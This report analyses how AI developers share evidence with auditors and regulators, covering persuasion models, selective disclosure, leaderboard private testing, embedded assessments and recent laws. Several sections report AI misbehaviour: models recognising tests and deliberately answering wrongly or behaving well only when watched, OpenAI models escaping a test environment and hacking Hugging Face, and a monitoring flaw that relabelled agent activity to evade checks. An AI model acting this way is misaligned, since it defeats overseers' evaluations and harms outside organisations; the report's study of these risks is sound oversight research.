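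The best private signals usually fail this test even when L is 1. With these signals, the sender never sends "reject" in the good state, so a single leaked "reject" proves that the state is bad. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with a seller and three buyers whose persuasion levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.001. When the product is bad, the seller expects a payoff of about 0.9 if its messages stay private. If the others see the most cautious buyer's message, the expected payoff falls to about 0.002.

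The seller can protect itself by sending some unfavourable messages about good products too, so that a leaked one no longer proves the product is bad. If the product is good, the seller tosses a coin for each buyer to decide whether to recommend buying. If the product is bad, the seller makes its original recommendations a quarter as often as before. Each buyer then follows a recommendation to buy, whichever one other message they see, and the seller's expected payoff from a bad product is about 0.22.

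The general theorem is that, if more adopters never make the sender worse off, protecting against L leaks divides the sender's payoff by a factor of at most order 2^L. The factor is only of order L when the payoff is submodular, as it is for a developer that needs just one approval. When the payoff is supermodular, the worst-case factor is of order 2^L or the number of receivers, whichever is smaller. In the worst case, about three leaks could therefore make private messages to ten auditors no more useful to the developer than a public report.

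Random leaks usually reduce the sender's payoff less. If the payoff is supermodular and a single randomly chosen receiver sees the leaked messages, the payoff falls by at most a constant factor, however many messages leak. If every receiver sees them, the factor can grow in proportion to the number of leaked messages.

The worst cases involve receivers with very different standards, and the developer loses much less with the panel of three identical auditors. If it wants to be safe against any one auditor talking to any other, it has to accept 60% approval instead of 75%. Further leaks don't reduce approval any more, because the signal is public and every auditor has already seen it.

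### Would the auditors share truthfully?

Auditors who all get the same payoff from the panel's decision have no reason to mislead one another. If the others tell the truth and use the reports well, a false report can only lead to a decision that is worse for the liar too.

When auditors have different standards, one can do better by withholding a result from the others. Suppose A has a test result that implies a model is 60% likely to be safe, while B and C have seen nothing and would reject it. B and C approve a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. A requires 75%, because it counts a wrongful approval as three times as bad as a good approval is good. If A shares the result, B and C approve the model, and A's expected value is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. If A says nothing, they reject it and A gets 0. A lenient auditor may instead be tempted to keep a bad result from stricter colleagues.

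Auditors who share the original test report instead of a summary can't misstate the results, but they can still withhold the report. *Strategic Disclosure in Networks* (Squintani, 2025) studies information that people can withhold but not falsify, and that reaches a decision maker through intermediaries. In equilibrium, the decision maker learns everything only if all the other people in the network are biased in the same direction relative to the decision maker. For example, a cautious assessor that reports to a regulator through a lenient institute cannot count on the institute to pass on every bad result. When everyone may hold information that is useful to everyone else, Squintani finds that the best network is a line ordered by preference, in which people talk to those whose aims are closest to their own.

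Auditors who agree about safety may still compete for the developer's cooperation. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi cite research on Alaskan salmon crews, who cooperate but tell one another only part of what they know because they are also rivals. An auditor that shares results may lose its access to the next model, while colleagues who stay silent get the same benefit at no risk. On the panel of three, each auditor's payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.70 if the developer merely expects B to talk to A. The total gain is 0.45, but only B risks losing access. If losing access would reduce each auditor's payoff by more than 0.15, nobody will share, even though the panel as a whole might gain from it. The developer can increase that loss by making confidentiality a condition of access, and it has a motive to do so because private messages win it 150 more approvals per thousand models than a public report.

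## What if the developer runs tests in secret and shows only the good results?

Auditors who compare what they were told can find a bad result only if the developer showed it to at least one of them, and a developer that tests in secret can hide its failures from them all. If an auditor is wrong about how many tests the developer ran, secret testing can push that auditor far below the 0.70 floor, even without any voting, externality or second auditor.

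### How realistic is commitment?

The persuasion model assumes that the developer commits to a signal before seeing the results and that the auditor knows the signal. Both assumptions fail if the developer tests an AI model throughout its development and decides afterwards what to publish.

Drug trials only partly meet these assumptions, even though Kamenica and Gentzkow regard them as a close fit. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that companies can run more trials after a drug is approved, without registering them in advance, and sometimes hide or delay the findings. They cite a study of 4,209 trials that were due to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% did so within the one-year limit.

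In their model, the sender commits to one public test. It may then run more tests in private and choose which results to show, and the receiver doesn't know how many it can run. In the running example, the developer can still get its 60% approval rate. After "approve", the auditor already does what the developer wants, so another good result wouldn't help. After "reject", the auditor knows that the AI model is unsafe, and no further test could show otherwise. Since the developer gains nothing by testing again in either case, the auditor has no reason to suspect that it did.

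This changes if the auditor has more than two options. In an example adapted from Dai and colleagues, the auditor can also allow a limited release. It does so when the probability that a model is safe is between 1/3 and 2/3, and it allows a full release when the probability is higher. A limited release is worth 2 to the developer and a full release is worth 3. With a prior of 0.3, 300 of every 1,000 models are safe. The developer's best signal sends the auditor the same message about all 300 safe models and 600 of the unsafe ones, and all 900 get a limited release.

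But a developer that can secretly run one more, perfectly accurate test will run it and show the result whenever the model is safe, to win a full release. An auditor that expects this becomes suspicious when no extra result arrives. Dai and colleagues prove that if the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the developer can run the extra test, the developer always gets less than it would with full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* has an earlier result that is more favourable to senders, but it uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, in which a receiver may disbelieve unexpected proof that the state is good.

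The developer has trouble proving that it has hidden nothing because the auditor doesn't know how many tests it can run. If the auditor knew that the developer could run exactly five extra tests, the developer could run five meaningless ones and show all the results to prove that it had hidden none.

A developer may also know something before the public test begins, as a drug company does from its animal studies. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds that this private information can help or hurt the receiver. If bad results cost the sender more than good ones, as in a drug trial where the company has to treat the patients its drug failed, a sender with promising private information chooses a more informative test to set itself apart, and the receiver benefits. If good results cost more, senders with different information may all choose the same test,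 and the receiver can be worse off than if the sender had known nothing beforehand. An AI evaluation would resemble the drug trial if bad results led to expensive repairs.

The other assumption, that the auditor knows the signal, is easier to defend if the two sides deal with each other often. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who infers the signal from past messages and outcomes. Their upper bound on the sender's loss shrinks as the record grows, but it is large when the receiver's posterior is close to the point where its decision would change. The developer's best signal puts the posterior exactly at that point. However long the record is, then, roughly half the time it will show slightly too few safe models among those that received an "approve" message, and an auditor relying on it won't approve. To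 be sure of approval, the developer would have to offer better evidence. The auditor also has to learn afterwards whether each model was safe, which may take years or never happen.

### Evidence that a developer can withhold but not forge

Economists have another theory, called verifiable disclosure, for a sender that sees its results before deciding which to withhold. In these models, the sender cannot forge evidence.

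Suppose an auditor knows that a developer has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and judges the developer by its expected score. If all developers stayed silent, the auditor would expect a 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would do better to show their scores. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so developers with a 2 would do the same, and silence could then only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) traces the idea to work by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom at the start of the 1980s.

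Unravelling would help the auditor in the running example. If the auditor knew that the developer had the result of a perfect evaluation, it would correctly treat silence as proof that the model was unsafe. The developer's approval rate would fall from 60% to 30%. A developer that cannot commit is therefore not always more dangerous than one that can.

The argument fails if the auditor doesn't know what evidence exists. In 1985, Ronald Dye introduced a model in which the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose half of developers have no score. Those with a 1 or 2 can stay silent and look like developers that never ran the test. The auditor expects a silent developer to have about 2.6, the average of the hidden scores and the missing ones, with each missing score counted as 3, so only developers with a 3 or more disclose. Developers hiding a 1 or 2 gain at the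 expense of those that really have no score, which the auditor would otherwise have rated 3.

A rational auditor is still no worse off than with no disclosure, but an additional source of evidence does not always help. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, adding a second informed sender can make the first disclose so much less that the receiver learns less overall. When concealment is costly, for example because regulators fine companies for it, each sender discloses more when the other does.

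Withheld results can be hard to spot even in a detailed report. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a receiver who can't tell whether the sender omitted data or how much data it had. The paper finds that the sender does close to its best by claiming a state that may be better than the true one and showing a large body of evidence with the mix of results that the claimed state would produce. A developer following this strategy would include a few failures, because a good model would normally have some.

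### Six tests, one result

In an example constructed for this report, a safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test independently with probability 0.4. The prior is still 0.3.

If the developer runs one test and reports it honestly, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.52. The auditor approves after a pass and rejects after a failure. Out of every 1,000 models, the auditor judges all 300 safe ones and 420 of the 700 unsafe ones correctly, so it is right 72% of the time.

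Suppose the developer runs six tests in secret and shows the auditor one pass if it has any. An unsafe model fails all six with probability 0.6⁶, or less than 5%, so the developer can show a genuine pass for 667 of the 700 unsafe models. An auditor that believes the developer ran only one test will approve all 667, and its decisions will be right 33% of the time.

| Tests the developer ran | Auditor approves if it believes there was one test | That auditor is right | An auditor that sees every result is right |
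|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 89% |
| 3 | 85% | 45% | 96% |
| 6 | 97% | 33% | 99.7% |

A second hidden test is enough to bring the auditor below 70%. With each further test, the developer learns more about the model and misleads the auditor more.

The 0.70 floor does not hold for this auditor because the auditor is mistaken about the signal. If it knew that the developer ran six tests and would show at most one pass, it would put the probability of "safe" after a pass at only 0.31, reject every model and be right 70% of the time. An auditor that is unsure whether the developer ran one test or six should approve after a single pass only if it is at least 95% sure that there was just one. An honest developer that ran a single test cannot prove it, so it gets no approvals from a less confident auditor.

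Pooling results doesn't help here. Suppose there are three auditors, and the developer shows each a different pass from the same six tests whenever it has enough passes. If it has only one or two, it shows some auditors the same pass. When the auditors meet, they assume they have seen every test. Three different passes make them 87% confident that the model is safe, but only 48% of models with at least three passes are safe. Averaged over all the models they approve, meeting raises their confidence from 52% to 79%. They still approve 967 models per thousand, of which 31% are safe, and their decisions are still right for only 33% of all models.

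Pooling results harms a stricter auditor. An auditor that approves only at a posterior of at least 0.75 would reject a model after seeing one pass. After pooling three passes, it approves 300 safe models and 319 unsafe ones per thousand. Because it counts a wrongful approval three times as heavily as a good one, it ends up 657 points worse off than if it had rejected them all. Comparing messages exposed unsafe models in the earlier examples because at least one auditor had always seen "reject", but it can't do so here because no auditor has seen a failure.

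A complete list of the tests the developer ran corrects the error, even without the results. A developer with a safe model has six passes and will show them all, so an auditor that sees fewer than six knows the model failed at least one test. With the list, the auditor is right 99.7% of the time. The auditor must be able to check the list, however, and a developer that expects to hand it over may run fewer tests.

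A weaker rule would also work. In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Lou (2023) considers a sender that can stop reporting at any point but must report every result before that point. Under this rule, running a series of secret tests again amounts to choosing a single signal. In the example, a developer whose unsafe model failed its first test could not show a later pass without also showing the failure, and the auditor would be right at least 72% of the time. Alternatively, the auditor could run one new test itself and approve only if the model passed that too. It would then be right 73% of the time.

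### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI is that of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

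"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the score they preferred. The study identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta's total rises to 43 if a separate leaderboard for image understanding is included. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

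Publishing only the best of several scores overstates a model's performance even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gain was much larger in a simulation, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise.

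LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it put the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would remove it over time. It also said that any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. The scores were within that margin, so the experiment with identical copies shows how luck can change a ranking but does not establish a large bias.

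*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, points out that a developer that tries many versions may pick one that is really better or one that was merely lucky. The simulation counts both as distortion, although helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good objection to the 100-point figure, but it assumes that the developer releases the version it tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters, and the operator said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Someone comparing the published scores would have thought they all described one model.

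Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that offers a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same one. But developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, and the policy requires neither. Like the auditor's own test in the example, the votes on the public release remove the luck from a published score but do not reveal how many versions the developer tried.

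There is also evidence against widespread distortion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made two estimates of models' general ability, one from benchmarks whose results leading developers had published and one from benchmarks whose results they had not. If developers trained for certain benchmarks or reported only flattering ones, the first estimate should be higher. The study found no statistically significant sign of this. However, this comparison would not detect a developer that discarded weaker versions of its model before release, and it covers general ability, whereas an auditor may care about one dangerous skill.

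Outsiders can rarely check a particular result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark and found that 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party. Of 50,461 individual results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them, and the gaps were widest when developers reported on their own models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' chemical and biological safety reports and found that they also varied considerably in what they included. It suggests that developers publicly register in advance which results would indicate a substantial rise in risk. This would bring developers closer to the commitment that the persuasion model assumes.

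### What if the developer knows how it will be audited?

An audited company that has some choice over how to calculate a figure can mislead without hiding a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. The auditor can check the true value in some rounds. They try five ways of misreporting against five audit policies.

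In one example, the company calculates the figure in five defensible ways and reports the highest. With the assumed spread among the results, this adds nearly 5 percentage points on average. In another, the company reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points to the figure. The auditor allows for random error, so it accepts a larger discrepancy from a smaller sample. For a true figure near 40%, it would tolerate a gap of about 3 points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points with 100, so it doesn't detect the added 5 points in the smaller sample. A company that knows the audit dates can also report honestly on those dates and exaggerate on all the others.

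Each trick needs a different remedy. A minimum sample size deals with the second trick, and keeping randomly chosen audit dates secret deals with the third. The simulation cannot show how common such behaviour is, because Burnat and Davidson chose the strategies and numbers themselves. Their auditor can also find out the true figure whenever it checks, which many AI auditors cannot do.

A developer can also keep the test itself secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate six AI developers over 40 rounds, along with an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of customers. The developers decide how much to invest in different abilities and in safety, partly in response to benchmark scores. In the simulation, a published score can rise but never fall, which has the same effect as developers hiding every result worse than their best so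 far.

When the evaluator keeps the test questions and their weighting private, the gap between a benchmark's scores and customers' satisfaction shrinks on most benchmarks but grows on a few. Secrecy makes a test harder to train for, but it doesn't ensure that the test rewards what customers need. Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to investigate, because the model's structure partly determines the size of the gap.

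### Models that recognise tests

A complete and honest list of results can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected a test and switched to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen designed its cars to do this, but an AI model might do it without its developer's knowledge and so mislead both the developer and the auditor.

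Kovařík and colleagues describe an early case involving Anthropic's Claude 3.7. According to the test materials, a high score in biology would prevent the model's release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers, then noted that this looked like a test of its honesty and answered correctly. Kovařík and colleagues expected models to get better at recognising tests.

An ordinary safety argument also depends heavily on models not recognising when they are being tested. Suppose an AI coding assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and an untrustworthy one writes deliberately insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is untrustworthy falls below 1 in 20,000. But if an untrustworthy assistant can always recognise a test and behave well in it, it will pass all 1,000, and the probability will stay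 at 50%.

If the assistant acts strategically, the tests are weaker evidence than they seem, even if it can't recognise them. Suppose an untrustworthy assistant will do 10,000 real tasks if it passes, and wants to write insecure code in as many as possible. Its best plan is to do so in about one of every 1,000 tasks, including the tests. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and there is a 27% chance that an assistant that passes is untrustworthy.

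In the running example, suppose the developer runs one test and reports it honestly, but an unsafe model sometimes recognises the test and passes on purpose. If the auditor doesn't allow for this, its accuracy falls below 70% when unsafe models recognise only about one test in 20, and to 51% when they recognise half.

More tests don't help against a model that recognises all of them. After six honestly reported passes, the auditor would be 99% confident that the model was safe, but it would approve every unsafe model and be right 30% of the time. An auditor that knew how often models recognised its tests would reject every model and still be right 70% of the time. To do better, it would need a test that the model could not distinguish from real use, or evidence that did not depend on the model's behaviour.

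## What do AI developers show to different auditors and regulators today?

In 2026, AI developers gave different auditors different evidence, but no documented case shows that this left the auditors worse off than if the developers had disclosed nothing. Auditors do not vote on whether a developer may release a model, and the developer can release it without their approval. Some of the theory's other conditions for harm exist. Much of the evidence is confidential, a model that one country tolerates can harm people in another, and each developer has a lot of influence over what its auditors examine.

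### Testing from outside

Auditors have usually tested models remotely, shortly before release, and divided the work by subject. OpenAI described one such division, for its o3 model, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomous action. METR, a nonprofit, also tested autonomy and checked whether the model cheated on its tasks. Pattern Labs tested hacking skills such as evading detection, and Apollo Research tested for deception and scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate).

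*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reproduces extracts from OpenAI's contracts with external testers. A tester needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and had to keep confidential both its results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that it never made payment depend on the results. It also published its own summaries of the tests. But without OpenAI's permission, an auditor under such a contract could not tell another auditor what it had found in an unreleased model or what the contract's terms were.

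### The first auditors inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can then examine how the company uses and controls its own models, which they couldn't learn by testing a finished model remotely.

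In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's public report described no formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had refused to act.

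The second followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated on site at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI extended their visit from two days to six and gave them fuller records when they asked. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except an agreed description of the scope and terms. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered OpenAI's account, the outside ones, and what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

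Employees of METR and Redwood also spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR published the results in October and reported new vulnerabilities.

METR has also read confidential versions of documents that Anthropic publishes in redacted form. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The May review shows that METR could publish an unfavourable verdict under its arrangement with Anthropic.

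### One auditor and four developers

Most of the theory considers one developer facing several auditors, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved one auditor and four developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

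METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that they had no right to approve. As a courtesy, they received a draft a week before publication.

METR acknowledged limits to this process. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and nobody outside would know. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also depends on good relations with developers, which affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

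If a company withdrew silently, readers would lose evidence about that company, but the evidence about the others would be no less accurate. The withdrawal could still mislead anyone who judged the whole industry by the remaining companies, because a company with bad results has more reason to leave.

### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators would have desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially or security sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised employee-like access, and Elon Musk of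 xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic announced Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

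Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. It announced that METR would have employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators, and mentioned early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. METR sent six people. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

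Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how this division of control works in practice. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what the missing evidence implies, and METR itself found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

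The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative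 than "less than two". The two versions were consistent, but the public one was vaguer about a number very close to an important threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the first three, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

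| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | Faults in training and alignment, using methods that analyse a model's internal workings | Model internals |
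| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A few models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |

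METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within the selected training run and the agreed access.

The rules on publication differ between assessors. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

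Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz considers close to contract work.

OpenAI published the four assignments, so each assessor knows broadly what the others are examining. The terms Transluce lists do not include a right to exchange confidential findings with the other three. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks at the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

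None of the assessors can stop a release. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. When OpenAI set out the committee's role, it gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security.

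Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### The dispute over publication

Two days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations behind these agreements, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In public, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

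According to these sources, the companies worried most that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. Possible safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

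Developers also have security reasons for limiting publication. Anthropic said that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how it trains its models, were commercially sensitive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is sensible if attackers could exploit the problem, but other auditors may remain unaware of it in the meantime. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

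The agreements that followed let the auditors (METR at Anthropic, Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI) control their conclusions, but also let the developers remove much of the supporting evidence. However, Transluce cannot publish its findings about internal models at all.

### What the law requires

Regulators rely less on negotiation than auditors do, but they don't all receive the same evidence either. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. A developer that signs it agrees to give the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, and a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. The developer must also report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test its models. The public may see only summaries of the framework and the model reports.

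California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Charnock et al.). They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but the law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

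New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California allows 15 days for the same kind of report.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies with the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the first of these audits in 2028. The developer chooses its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts.

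Regulators in different places will often read the same published documents but receive different confidential material. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. California and the public see that document, while the AI Office also receives the full version of the European framework.

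None of these four sets of rules requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market.

### Do these arrangements meet the conditions for harm?

The losses calculated for approval panels depend on a quota, such as two approvals out of three. The 2026 arrangements have nothing like such a quota. OpenAI's four assessors write separate reports, and the company does not need a particular number of them to be favourable. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, so it is closer to a lone auditor with a veto. If it acts on its own judgement and understands how OpenAI selected the evidence, it is protected from ending up worse off, as a lone auditor would be.

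Spillovers between regulators, by contrast, do exist. If one regulator accepts a developer's account of its safeguards too readily, organisations outside that regulator's territory share the risk. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to another company, which had not released them. Charnock and colleagues list similar cases. Anthropic disclosed that its internal models had gained access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during security tests, and one of Meta's models reportedly broke into another company's systems in the same way.

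Whether disclosure makes such a spillover worse depends on what a regulator does when it has no evidence. In the earlier example, regulator A would reject every model without the 3/7 signal. The signal leads it to approve 300 unsafe models per thousand, and each causes regulator B a loss of 0.5.

Suppose A can stop a release only if it knows the model is unsafe. Without evidence, A has to let all 700 unsafe models through. With the 3/7 signal, A can identify 400 of them and stops those. In both cases, B receives no evidence and gives its usual verdict.

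| What A can do | B's payoff if A sees nothing | B's payoff if A gets the 3/7 signal |
|---|---|---|
| A must approve every release | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| A can only stop models it knows are unsafe | 0.35 | 0.55 |

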